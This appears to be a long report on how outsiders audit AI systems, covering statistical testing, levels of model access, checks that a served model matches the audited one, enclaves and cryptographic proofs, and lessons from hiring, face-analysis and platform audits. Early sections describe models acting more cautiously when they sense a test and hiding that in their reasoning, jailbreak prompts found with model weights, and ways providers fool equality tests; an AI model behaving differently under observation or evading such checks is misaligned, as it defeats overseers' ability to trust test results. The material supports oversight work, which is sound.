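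A bigger limitation is that the calculation covers only the kind of conversation the auditor sampled. If the 3,000 conversations imitate those of ordinary customers, they might not include a trick that works every time for someone seeking a nerve agent recipe. The auditor needs a separate test that imitates people who look for such tricks, and perhaps others for long conversations, other languages and versions of the assistant that can search the web.

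Recent models also often detect that they are being tested. A model that behaves better when it detects a test can pass one of any length and still fail more often with customers. Krywko reports that researchers at Transluce found frontier models slightly more cautious with people they took for AI company employees, and that newer models no longer show in their reasoning that they have made this identification. A test without failures is therefore weaker evidence than the formula implies, though nobody yet knows how much weaker.

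### What each kind of access can establish

Running more conversations doesn't help if the outputs lack the information the auditor needs. The table uses the categories from *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024), which adds a fourth kind of access, called outside-the-box, to the usual three.

| Access | What the auditor can do | What this can establish | What remains open |
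|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Send prompts and read the answers | That a failure exists, and how common it is in the conversations sampled | Whether the model has rarer or better-hidden failures, and what causes them |
| Grey-box | Also see some internal information, such as the probability the model gave each word | The same things more precisely; some signs that an answer doesn't come from the prompt or model claimed | Abilities that appear only after retraining |
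| White-box | Examine all of the model's internal workings, run stronger attacks and retrain it | Whether suppressed abilities come back; how the model holds up against the best known attacks | How the company trained the model and made its decisions |
| Outside-the-box | Read code, training data, records and internal test results | Whether the company has described its training and tests correctly | How the model behaves in situations nobody has tested |

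Casper and colleagues' basic objection to black-box audits is that a model accepts too many possible prompts to test them all. Without further assumptions, no finite number of prompts can rule out a failure. Black-box testers also can't easily tell whether the model refused a request or a separate filter blocked it.

An auditor who has the model's internal numbers, or *weights*, can calculate how a small change to a prompt would affect the answer, and use this to search for prompts that make the model fail. These prompts often look like gibberish, so a human tester would be unlikely to think of them. Some attacks developed this way on openly available models have also worked on closed ones such as GPT-4 and Claude 2, so an auditor without the weights can still find some failures by trying such attacks.

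Retraining can reveal knowledge that a model normally refuses to share, which is why OpenAI's researchers retrained gpt-oss before releasing it. A few new examples can be enough, so the test also matters for a closed model that someone might steal or that customers can retrain.

Looking inside a model can sometimes also provide evidence that a fault is absent. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether an assistant changes its answers to flatter a user's politics. Black-box tests can only collect examples in which its answers didn't change. But if a program that reads the model's internal activity can't detect whether the user claimed to be conservative or liberal, the assistant is unlikely to be adjusting its answers to that information. Casper and colleagues admit that such methods are imperfect and that researchers can't yet analyse a large model thoroughly.

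### Is more access always better?

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit. Black-box tests work on any kind of AI system, carry less risk of leaks and show how the system behaves. This position is compatible with Casper and colleagues' view that black-box access is not enough, but it does not settle when an auditor needs more.

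*Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) provides the best evidence on this question. The researchers trained small neural networks to audit models. They varied the size of these networks, how much of a model each could see and how many queries it could make, then measured how well each combination did on three tasks.

In the first task, the automated auditor estimated how differently a model treated two groups of people. More queries and a larger auditor both helped a lot, while access to the model's internals hardly helped. This is unsurprising because the estimate compares two averages of the model's outputs. The claim of fewer than 1 failure in 1,000 is also about outputs, so an auditor checking it should probably ask for more conversations before the weights.

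In the second task, a dishonest developer sometimes gave the auditor the model's response to a different question. An auditor that saw only yes-or-no answers did no better than chance, no matter how many it saw. Each further layer of access generally improved its performance, and the layer closest to the input added information that later ones had lost.

For the third task, Goyal and colleagues used four language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters and asked the auditor to separate lies from honest replies. They scored it on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. With 3,000 transcripts but no access to the model's internal layers, the auditor averaged 0.90. With 100 transcripts and access to one layer, it averaged 0.92, and with 3,000 transcripts and one layer, it reached 0.98. Access to more layers added almost nothing on average.

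Access to one layer is much more limited than access to the whole model but can be as useful as thousands of transcripts, so auditors and developers may have room to negotiate. But the auditors did far worse on kinds of lie they had not trained on. With full access and all the data, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67, and on one kind of lie more access made the results worse. Even with complete access, an auditor could miss a new form of deception.

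The first two tasks used tiny models with five inputs, so the results can help show which claims need deeper access but can't set a legal minimum for frontier models. Goyal and colleagues cite clearer evidence for deeper access from an exercise in which researchers gave a model a hidden objective and asked several teams to find it. A team with the weights and training data succeeded, but the team that could only send prompts failed.

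### Keeping secrets during an audit

Companies have good reasons to be careful about giving outside auditors access to their models. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) note in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that word probabilities alone can reveal details of a model's size and design. An auditor who studies the safety filters also learns how to get past them.

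Companies can reduce these risks without refusing access. An auditor could write and debug its analysis on a mock model, then send it to the developer's servers and receive only the results. This would allow most white-box methods without letting anyone copy the weights. An auditor who works at the company's offices could get a temporary account that shuts off automatically. Casper and colleagues argue that employees may be a greater risk than auditors because rival developers keep trying to hire them. That may be true, but auditors still add to the number of people who know the secrets.

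Testers are often short of time as well as access. Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute each had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release, according to Charnock and colleagues. They also warn that limits on how fast testers can query a public model may prevent them from getting statistically meaningful results. For example, a tester using an account limited to 200 conversations a day would need 15 days to complete 3,000.

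The EU's code of practice requires "appropriate" access for outside evaluators but doesn't define the term. Charnock and colleagues propose three levels, each combining a type of model access with an amount of information given to the evaluator. Black-box access might be enough for a minor update, whereas a model with a large jump in abilities would need grey-box access or more. This is a sensible starting point, though a developer may not know how large the jump is until someone has tested the model.

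### Repeating the company's own tests

An auditor can begin by regrading the company's stored transcripts, which takes little effort and shows whether staff counted the dangerous answers correctly. The auditor can then rerun the same questions on the same version of the model. Finally, the auditor can try new questions of the same kind, in case the model learned in training how to answer the old ones.

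To rerun a company's test, an auditor needs the exact model version, the hidden instructions the company gave it, the filter settings and the amount of randomness in its answers. The auditor also needs to know how many attempts the company allowed per question and whether staff tested a retrained copy. If the original test involved retraining the model, the company should share its code too, since working out suitable settings from scratch can take weeks or months.

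Repeating a test won't reproduce the original answers word for word. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) sent 100 questions to several commercial services with the randomness turned off. The answers never exactly matched those from the researchers' own copies of the same models, probably because of small differences in hardware and software.

Auditors therefore have to compare failure rates. Suppose the company found 2 dangerous answers in 3,000 conversations and the auditor finds 5 in the same number. If the true rate were the same in both tests, a gap at least that large would appear by chance nearly half the time, so the auditor has no reason to accuse the company. If the auditor finds 12, a gap at least that large would appear by chance only about 1% of the time, and the company would have to explain what it did differently.

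### Is the public using the audited model?

A correct audit of one model is little use to customers who are using another. An auditor that can't inspect the company's servers can statistically compare the audited model's answers with the answers customers receive, using the method in *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024).

The auditor sends the same prompts several times to the audited model and to the public service. It then measures how alike any two answers are by counting the positions at which they have the same word or part of a word. If both sets come from one model, answers from different sets should be about as alike as answers from the same set. The test statistic is

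difference = similarity within set A + similarity within set B − 2 × similarity between A and B

where each similarity is an average over pairs of answers to the same prompt. To find out how large a difference chance alone would produce, the auditor shuffles the answers between the two sets many times and recalculates it.

The test typically caught an altered model 77% of the time, using 20 to 25 prompts and about 10 answers to each. In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues used it to check 31 commercial versions of Meta's open Llama models, for less than $1 each, and found that 11 differed from the originals. Some of the companies may have compressed the model to save money or made a mistake in setting it up, so the differences do not necessarily mean they were cheating.

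A provider can deceive the auditor in several ways. Cai and colleagues found that the test became no better than chance when a provider sent only a fifth of requests to a compressed version of the model. A provider could also recognise well-known test questions and send only those to the genuine model. Word probabilities are much better evidence than text, but the provider can stop supplying them.

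Newer tests handle partial substitution better. In *API-TAIL* (2026), researchers at the company TokenRhythm Technologies first adjust for legitimate differences between providers, such as how random they make the answers, and then count the answers that still look out of place. In simulations where providers swapped out 10% of answers, their test used 200 requests and detected the swap at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. It wrongly flagged honest providers no more than 7% of the time. But in one setting, where the substitute was an earlier release of the same model, it almost never detected the swap, even when 25% of answers were replaced. The tester also needs the model's weights, which for a closed model only the developer or an auditor with special access would have.

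Passing a test is weaker evidence than failing one. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), a study of unofficial resellers, warns that passing an equality test doesn't certify that a provider is serving the model faithfully, because the test covers only the prompts tried. The auditor of the dangerous-instructions claim should include dangerous requests in the test prompts, because if the developer relaxed a filter after the audit, the model would still give the same answers about cooking and tax.

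### Testing inside a secure enclave

A *secure enclave* is a sealed-off part of a computer that even the computer's owner can't read or alter. It lets an auditor test a model without seeing the weights, and lets a developer submit to the test without seeing the questions. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, built a prototype that works as follows:

1. The enclave starts up with software that anyone can inspect, and its chip signs a statement of exactly what is running.
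2. The developer checks the statement and sends in the model in encrypted form. The auditor does the same with the test.
3. The enclave runs the test and releases only the overall score, with a signed record that ties the score to digital fingerprints of the model and the test.
4. The enclave publishes the record. Customers who later use the model inside an enclave can check that it has the same fingerprint.

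The last step also solves the problem of model identity without statistics. But the prototype, which ran a small, compressed Llama model on ordinary processors, produced fewer than two words a second. Each word cost about 48 times as much as on a graphics chip (GPU) without an enclave.

Most of that slowdown came from the lack of a GPU. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek and Copik, 2025) reports that models run in enclaves on Nvidia's H100 chips lost only 4–8% of their normal speed. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) reports a loss of 1–3% on the newer B200 chips with careful set-up, but 30–40% with standard software. When the loss is only a few percent, speed is no longer a good reason for a developer to refuse. Developers may even want enclaves for their own purposes. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual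 Machines* gives protecting model weights as one of two main reasons to adopt the technology.

Everyone involved has to trust the company that makes the enclave, and researchers have repeatedly found ways to attack such hardware. Running the test on enclaves from several makers would make a false result harder to produce, but it would also give a thief more places to steal the model from.

### Proving the result with mathematics

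A *zero-knowledge proof* removes the need to trust a chip maker. The developer publishes a *commitment*, a short fingerprint that fixes the model's weights without revealing them. With each answer, the developer produces a proof that the committed model gave that answer to that prompt. The checker poses random challenges about the calculation, and a developer that had used a different model would almost certainly fail one.

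These proofs were very slow until recently. *DiFR* (2025) cites a system that took about 44 minutes to prove each token (a word or part of a word) from a model with 7 billion parameters. Two systems from November 2026 are far faster. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes one that proves 4,096 tokens from a 32-billion-parameter model in about a minute and a half on one GPU. The other, FlashProve, which Anthropic announced in *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026), handles a 400-billion-parameter model that uses only a small fraction of its parameters for each token. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* that its proofs take 70 to 95 times as much computation as running the model normally.

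| Method | Extra cost | Hides the model? | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processor enclave (Schnabl and colleagues) | About 48 times the cost of a GPU | Yes | Very slow |
| H100 enclave (Chrapek and Copik) | 4–8% less speed | Yes | Trust in the chip maker |
| B200 enclave (Asad and Grunseid) | 1–3% less speed if set up well | Yes | Trust in the chip maker |
| Sable (Solberg) | 41–50 times the computing time | No | Suits only open models |
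| FlashProve (Pogorelec) | 70–95 times the work | Yes | Checks one word per proof by default |

A cost 50 times higher than normal would be too much for everyday use but may be acceptable for an audit. Solberg puts the cost of proving a 4,096-word request at 6.4 cents. At that price, proofs for 3,000 test conversations would cost about $190 and take one GPU a little over three days. Proofs for frontier models would cost more because the models are larger, but a developer would need to prove only the test conversations and perhaps a random sample of later ones.

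Both systems have limits that matter to an auditor. Each Sable proof reveals a little about the model's weights, and someone with about 20,000 proofs could reconstruct a secret model. The proofs also apply to a modified version of the model, which uses only whole numbers because the usual calculations vary slightly between machines. The modified version's first choice of next word matched the original's only 86% of the time, so the company would have to serve that version for the proofs to describe what customers get.

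FlashProve hides the weights, but its standard setting checks only one word of the output per proof, and it doesn't check the random sampling normally used to generate text. Solberg also points out that a reply cut short still passes as a shorter reply, so a dishonest developer could stop a reply just before the dangerous part. FlashProve can use each commitment for fewer than 700,000 batches of proofs. A later design, *FlashProve-Next* (2026), removes that limit but needs about 32 bytes of storage per parameter, or nearly 13 terabytes for a model of the same size.

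*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) describes another system that comes closer to what an auditor wants. It proves that a committed model reaches a claimed score on inputs the auditor chose. For a 13-billion-parameter model, the system took a little over two minutes to cover part of the calculation for one short input.

Enclaves and proofs can both show that a certain model produced certain answers. Someone still has to choose the questions and decide which answers are dangerous, so a developer could obtain a valid proof that its model passed an easy test.

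### Protection for researchers nobody invited

Some of the most informative tests come from people outside any formal audit, since a company can't prepare for a tester it doesn't know about. But someone who sends an assistant 3,000 requests for dangerous instructions looks like an attacker. The company may close the account or sue. In the United States, a researcher who gets past a system's protections might also worry about prosecution under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking.

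In 2022 the US Justice Department told its prosecutors not to bring charges under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act for good-faith security research. The policy doesn't stop companies from suing researchers or closing their accounts, and it may not cover research on problems other than security, such as whether an assistant gives worse financial advice to women.

A *safe harbour* is a promise, in law or in a company's terms, that researchers who follow certain rules won't be punished for their tests. The limited legal protection that Brundage and colleagues propose for auditors would also cover safety researchers. The rules could require researchers to leave other people's data alone and to tell the company about a dangerous flaw before publishing it.

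A real attacker could claim to be a researcher, so researchers could register with an independent body that keeps their account names secret from the company. If the company noticed suspicious requests, it could ask the body whether they came from a registered tester before closing the account. The company would not know in advance which accounts belonged to testers and so could not treat them better, which means the tests would still show what an ordinary customer gets.

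## Whether audits change what companies do

An audit achieves little if the company doesn't change what it does, even if the auditor had full access and ran enough tests. The best evidence on how companies respond comes from hiring software, face analysis and social media, because outsiders have audited these for longer than they have audited frontier models.

### What New York City's hiring audits compute

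Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers to get an independent bias audit before they use certain automated tools to decide whom to hire or promote. The audit must be less than a year old. Employers must also publish a summary of it on their website and tell candidates about the tool. The city can fine employers $500–1,500 per violation per day.

The main result is the *impact ratio*, which is one group's selection rate divided by the rate of the most successful group. Suppose 400 men and 300 women apply for a job, and the software lets 200 of the men and 126 of the women through to the next stage. The women's impact ratio is

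(126 ÷ 300) / (200 ÷ 400) = 0.42 / 0.50 = 0.84

The auditor repeats the calculation for racial groups and for combinations of race and sex. Federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, a rule of thumb called the *four-fifths rule*. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer with a ratio of 0.3 could publish the figure and keep using the software without breaking this law, though it might be breaking others.

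Some tools score applicants and leave the employer to choose a cut-off. For these, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. This can mislead if the employer interviews only the top 5%, because women could be as likely as men to score above the median and still rarely get an interview.

Many applicants also don't state their race or sex. If another 100 women in the example had left the question about sex blank, the published impact ratio would still be 0.84, whether the software rejected or selected them all. Counting them would lower women's selection rate to 126 out of 400 and their impact ratio to 0.63 if all were rejected, and would put women's selection rate above men's if all were selected.

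In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) calculated how missing demographic data could affect the impact ratios in the 116 audits they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. In 83% of the audits, some applicants' race or sex was missing. If those applicants were distributed in the worst possible way, 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8. Under the milder assumption that they resembled the other applicants, the figure was 28%.

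Even without this adjustment, 53% of the audits reported at least one ratio below 0.8, always in a comparison that involved race. Other audits revealed very little about real hiring. Some used randomly generated scores instead of real ones. The rules partly allow this, since auditors may use test data if there are too few real applicants. Auditors may also pool data from several employers that use the same software, so an employer can post an audit that includes few or none of its own applicants.

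### Employers decide whether the law covers them

The law applies only if a tool "substantially assists" or replaces human judgement, which the city's rules define as relying on the tool's output alone, giving it more weight than any other factor, or using it to overrule other conclusions. An employer that bases 40% of its decision on the software's score, 30% on an interview and 30% on the CV therefore needs an audit. Another employer using the same software doesn't need one if it gives the interview 40% and the score 30%, although an applicant could still miss out on the job because of a bad score. Nobody outside can see the weights, and the law has no formal procedure for challenging an employer's own judgement of whether the law applies to it.

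This makes the law's effect very hard to measure. For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers as a job seeker would, for up to 30 minutes each, in autumn 2023. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Some of the other employers were probably breaking the law, but some used no such software, and others had decided theirs didn't count. The researchers call this "null compliance", because an outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer needed one. Of the 26 employers that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said the law didn't apply to them.

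The study covered companies that tend to hire Cornell University graduates, only a few months after the law took effect, so the share of employers posting audits may be different at other companies or today. But Gerchick and colleagues searched for well over a year and found audits for only about 2% of the Fortune 500.

The published audits also probably show better results than the unpublished ones. Wright and colleagues collected 386 impact ratios, of which only nine were below 0.8, the threshold set by the four-fifths rule. Yet auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many, perhaps most, of the tools on the market fail that rule. Several said that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. One employer took down a report showing ratios below 0.8 for two groups, though it may have done so because it stopped using the software in New York.

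An employer with a bad audit result has a financial reason to hide it. At $1,500 a day, the fine for hiding it would be at most $547,500 a year for a single continuing violation. Publishing a low ratio could give rejected applicants evidence for a discrimination lawsuit that costs the employer far more.

Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reports that some employers avoided the tools altogether, even though the city wasn't enforcing the law. This was perhaps not the change lawmakers had hoped for. One company told Wright and colleagues that it still used such tools elsewhere but not for jobs in New York. Avoiding the tools helps applicants only if the people who replaced the software make fairer decisions than it did, and nobody has to audit those decisions.

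### The Comptroller's audit of enforcement

New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection relies mostly on complaints to enforce Local Law 144. In a December 2025 report, the New York State Comptroller called the department's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 "ineffective". According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the Comptroller's staff phoned the city's helpline with test complaints about hiring tools, and 75% of the calls never reached the department. In one case, the operator told the caller to complain to the employer.

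The department reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. When the Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies, they found at least 17 potential violations, in areas such as auditor independence and data quality. The department could have asked the city's technology office for help but didn't.

According to *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, a post by Timko and Schmidt for a firm that sells these bias audits, the department accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to handle complaints properly, examine audits more closely and check whether employers renew them each year. But it declined to set up a process for finding violators that nobody had complained about, or to investigate fully the 17 potential violations. It said it had limited resources and saw no evidence that many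 employers were breaking the law. The second reason is weak, because employers decide for themselves whether the law covers them and applicants rarely know that software was used to assess them.

The department has since become more aggressive. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a November warning from the law firm to its clients, describes a new commissioner, a larger budget and a new research and analytics division. It advises companies to list the automated hiring tools they use. It is not yet clear how much of this capacity will go to bias audits, since the department's early priorities also include pricing, subscriptions and workers' rights.

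### Gender Shades and uninvited audits

Researchers can also audit a product without asking the company. *Gender Shades*, a 2018 study by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, tested commercial programs from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese service Face++ that guess a person's sex from a photograph. It used pictures of members of parliament from several countries and published each program's error rates. All three programs were by far the least accurate on darker-skinned women.

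The three companies released new versions within seven months. Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, repeated the test on these versions and on systems from Amazon and Kairos, which the first study had not examined. The table gives the error rates for darker-skinned women.

| Company | Named in the first study? | First study | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face++ | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% |
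| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% |

Across all the photographs, the three named companies' error rates fell by 5.7 to 8.3 percentage points. In the follow-up, Amazon's overall error rate was 8.7% and Kairos's was 6.6%.

Public criticism probably played a part in this. The companies acted quickly, and they improved most on the group for which the study had reported their worst results, although that was also where they had the most room to improve. The follow-up can't rule out other causes. Face analysis was getting better everywhere, and the named companies may already have been working on the problem. Nobody measured Amazon and Kairos the first time, so the results show that they were behind in 2018 but not whether they had improved. A company could also have tuned its program to photographs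 like those in the test, without doing as well on blurry security camera images. A better experiment would have measured all five companies at the start and then published the results of only some, chosen at random.

In 2020, during protests over police violence, IBM stopped selling general-purpose face recognition software and Amazon suspended police use of its own. Companies faced many kinds of pressure by then, so these decisions are even harder to attribute to an audit, but they show that a company can respond to criticism by leaving a market as well as by fixing its product, as some New York employers did.

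Uninvited audits have since become part of official oversight. The 32 companies in the New York department's review came from lists that researchers at Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union had compiled while looking for bias audits. In the European Union, rules adopted in July 2025 set out how approved researchers can get non-public data from the largest online platforms. This removes one weakness of the Gender Shades approach, which works only on products that outsiders can test. But researchers have to apply for the data, so the platform will know it is being studied.

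### Yearly audits under the EU's Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to pay for an independent audit every year. Google's *DSA Audit Implementation Report* (2025) explains that the auditor gives a positive, positive with comments, or negative opinion on each legal duty. The platform then publishes the audit and an account of what it did in response.

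Auditors have been willing to find fault. In 2024, the first year, 18 of the 19 audited services received at least one negative opinion, and Wikipedia was the only exception. In the second year, 21 services had published their audits by early December 2025, and 19 of those had at least one negative opinion. These figures come from Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act*, which also gives the opinions on individual duties:

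| Opinion | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 72% | 79% |
| Positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Negative | 11% | 6% |

The share of negative opinions almost halved, which may mean that platforms fixed many of the faults their auditors had found. But four services were new to the audits in the second year, so the figures for the two years cover different groups of services. The percentages also come from KPMG, which carries out some of the audits and so has an interest in showing that they work. In the second year, negative opinions were most common for duties on content moderation, according to KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports*.

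Auditors criticized platforms much less for how they handle systemic risks, such as threats to elections or public health. Albert (2025), in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, finds that they mostly checked whether a platform had a documented process. For example, a platform must assess the risks before it launches a feature that could have a "critical" effect on them. Auditors of at least three services recommended a clearer policy on when to do this, but did not say whether any particular feature should have had an assessment. There was no agreed benchmark for "critical", so the auditors left platforms to set the standard that auditors would later use to judge them.

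In the first year, auditors gave no opinion on these duties for four services that the European Commission, which enforces the law, was already investigating. An industry group of audit firms had advised its members to withhold judgement in such cases, saying that the Commission might have evidence the auditor hadn't seen. Albert suspects that auditors also feared being sued if the Commission later disagreed with them.

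FTI Consulting, which audited the social network X, ignored this advice. It gave the only negative opinions on systemic risk in the first year, finding that X had not properly assessed how its recommendations, advertising and moderation affected these risks. X said that it had separately assessed the risks from its use of data, but could not produce the document. X then declined to carry out FTI's recommendations on systemic risk, arguing that the Commission's investigation might reach different conclusions. For the second year X hired BDO, which followed the industry group's advice and gave no conclusion on the duties under investigation. X therefore received no negative opinions on those duties that year, even though it had not had to fix anything.

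Changing auditors is legal, and some European rules on financial audits require it. Besides X, only AliExpress changed auditors in the second year, so most platforms kept auditors who had criticised them. But X's example shows how a platform can escape an unwelcome finding if nobody makes it respond to its previous auditor's findings before hiring a new one.

The Commission has other ways of making platforms act. On 5 December 2025 it fined X €120 million for misleading users with its verification badge and for insufficient transparency about advertising. TikTok avoided a fine by making binding commitments on advertising transparency. The Commission relied on its own investigation in both cases, so it is hard to say how much the audits contributed. They may still help regulators decide where to look. *Assessing What an EU Report Says About Systemic Risks* (Scott, 2025) reports that the Commission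 and national regulators spent a year studying the first audits and risk reports to identify the most common dangers.

### Which features seem to matter

| | New York's hiring audits | Gender Shades | Digital Services Act audits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criterion | A formula with no pass mark | Error rates for different groups on one set of photographs | Legal duties, some precise and some vague |
| Publication | On each employer's website, with no central list | By the researchers, naming the companies | By the platform, without confidential details |
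| Who follows up | A city department that mostly waits for complaints | The researchers, who repeated the test | The European Commission |
| Cost of a bad result | No fine, but a risk of lawsuits | Bad publicity | Possible fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover |
| Change afterwards | Some employers avoided the tools | Much lower error rates at the named companies | Fewer negative opinions, but little sign of progress on systemic risk |

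A clear criterion seems to help, because the company knows what to fix and outsiders can see whether it has. The companies audited in Gender Shades could work on a single number, but a platform that has to reduce threats to public debate has no such target and can respond to criticism by writing a better policy. Liberties, a European civil-liberties group, compared the platforms' first and second reports on risks to elections and public debate and found no meaningful progress in how the platforms described or dealt with those risks.

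New York's law has a precise formula but has had little measurable effect. It sets no pass mark, and the company decides whether to publish the results. Employers and auditors have also posted new audits at the same web address as the old ones, which makes it hard to see whether a tool has improved. By contrast, the Gender Shades researchers chose what to publish, so the companies could not withhold bad results.

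Evidence from older industries suggests that a regulator's penalties matter too. Pollution in Gujarat fell mostly at the plants that risked the harshest penalties, whereas Responsible Care's members faced no comparable threat and changed little. Gender Shades shows that bad publicity can sometimes replace a regulator, but the companies it covered were well known and could fix the fault fairly cheaply. A little-known employer, or a developer that would have to delay its main product for six months, might find it easier to put up with the criticism.

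The cases differ in too many ways to show how much each feature contributes, but they suggest that audits of AI developers will affect some practices more than others. If an auditor found that an assistant gave dangerous instructions in 8 of 1,000 test conversations rather than fewer than 1, the developer would know what to fix, and anyone with access could repeat the test. If the auditor found that the developer's managers paid too little attention to safety, the developer could set up a committee, and next year's auditor might have no way to tell whether the managers had changed.

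### Can a weak audit do harm?

An audit can let a company claim that it passed, and critics use the term *audit-washing* for audits that make a product look safer or fairer than anyone has shown it to be. Gerchick and colleagues found several examples in New York. One auditor declared that tools had "passed" even when data on race or sex were missing for the vast majority of applicants, and the researchers found no published audit in which this auditor had failed a tool. One seller said its audit had made sure that its screening features were free of any bias. Another product's dashboard showed every result in green, based entirely on test data.

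Employers that buy the software are probably most at risk of being misled. A hospital that sees that a tool "passed" an audit may not test it on its own applicants, even if the audit used none of the hospital's data. Job seekers are less likely to be misled because they rarely find the audits. Wright and colleagues' students often failed to find them after clicking through more than a dozen pages. Lawmakers could be misled too. When the law took effect, some news reports wrongly said that companies would have to prove their hiring software wasn't sexist or racist. A legislature that believed this would have little reason to pass a better law.

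However, these studies show that people made misleading claims but don't show that anyone relied on them. To measure the harm, a researcher could show some buyers of hiring software a weak audit and others no audit, and see which group asks for more evidence.

Defenders of early audits can reply that new systems improve with use, and that waiting for a perfect method would have taught people less. New York's law gave researchers 116 audits to criticise, and their criticism was specific enough for other lawmakers to use. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that employers register each audit with the regulator before using a tool, that the regulator publish all audits in one place, and that auditors calculate how much the missing data could change the result. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, also hope that their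 experience of selling software for these audits will help other cities write better laws.

Time alone doesn't seem to improve audits. Gerchick and colleagues found 2024 successors for only 13 of the 25 audit reports from New York's first year, possibly because some employers lost interest once they saw no penalty. X's second audit contained less information about the company's handling of systemic risk than its first. New York's department promised to do better only after the Comptroller checked its work and published the results.

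Weak audits are therefore more likely to be worthwhile when the law also funds someone to re-examine a sample of them and requires companies to answer old findings after they change auditors. In the meantime, auditors should be allowed to write "passed" only if the same sentence states what the tool passed and how much of the evidence was missing. This rule would prevent some of the false credibility that weak audits create.
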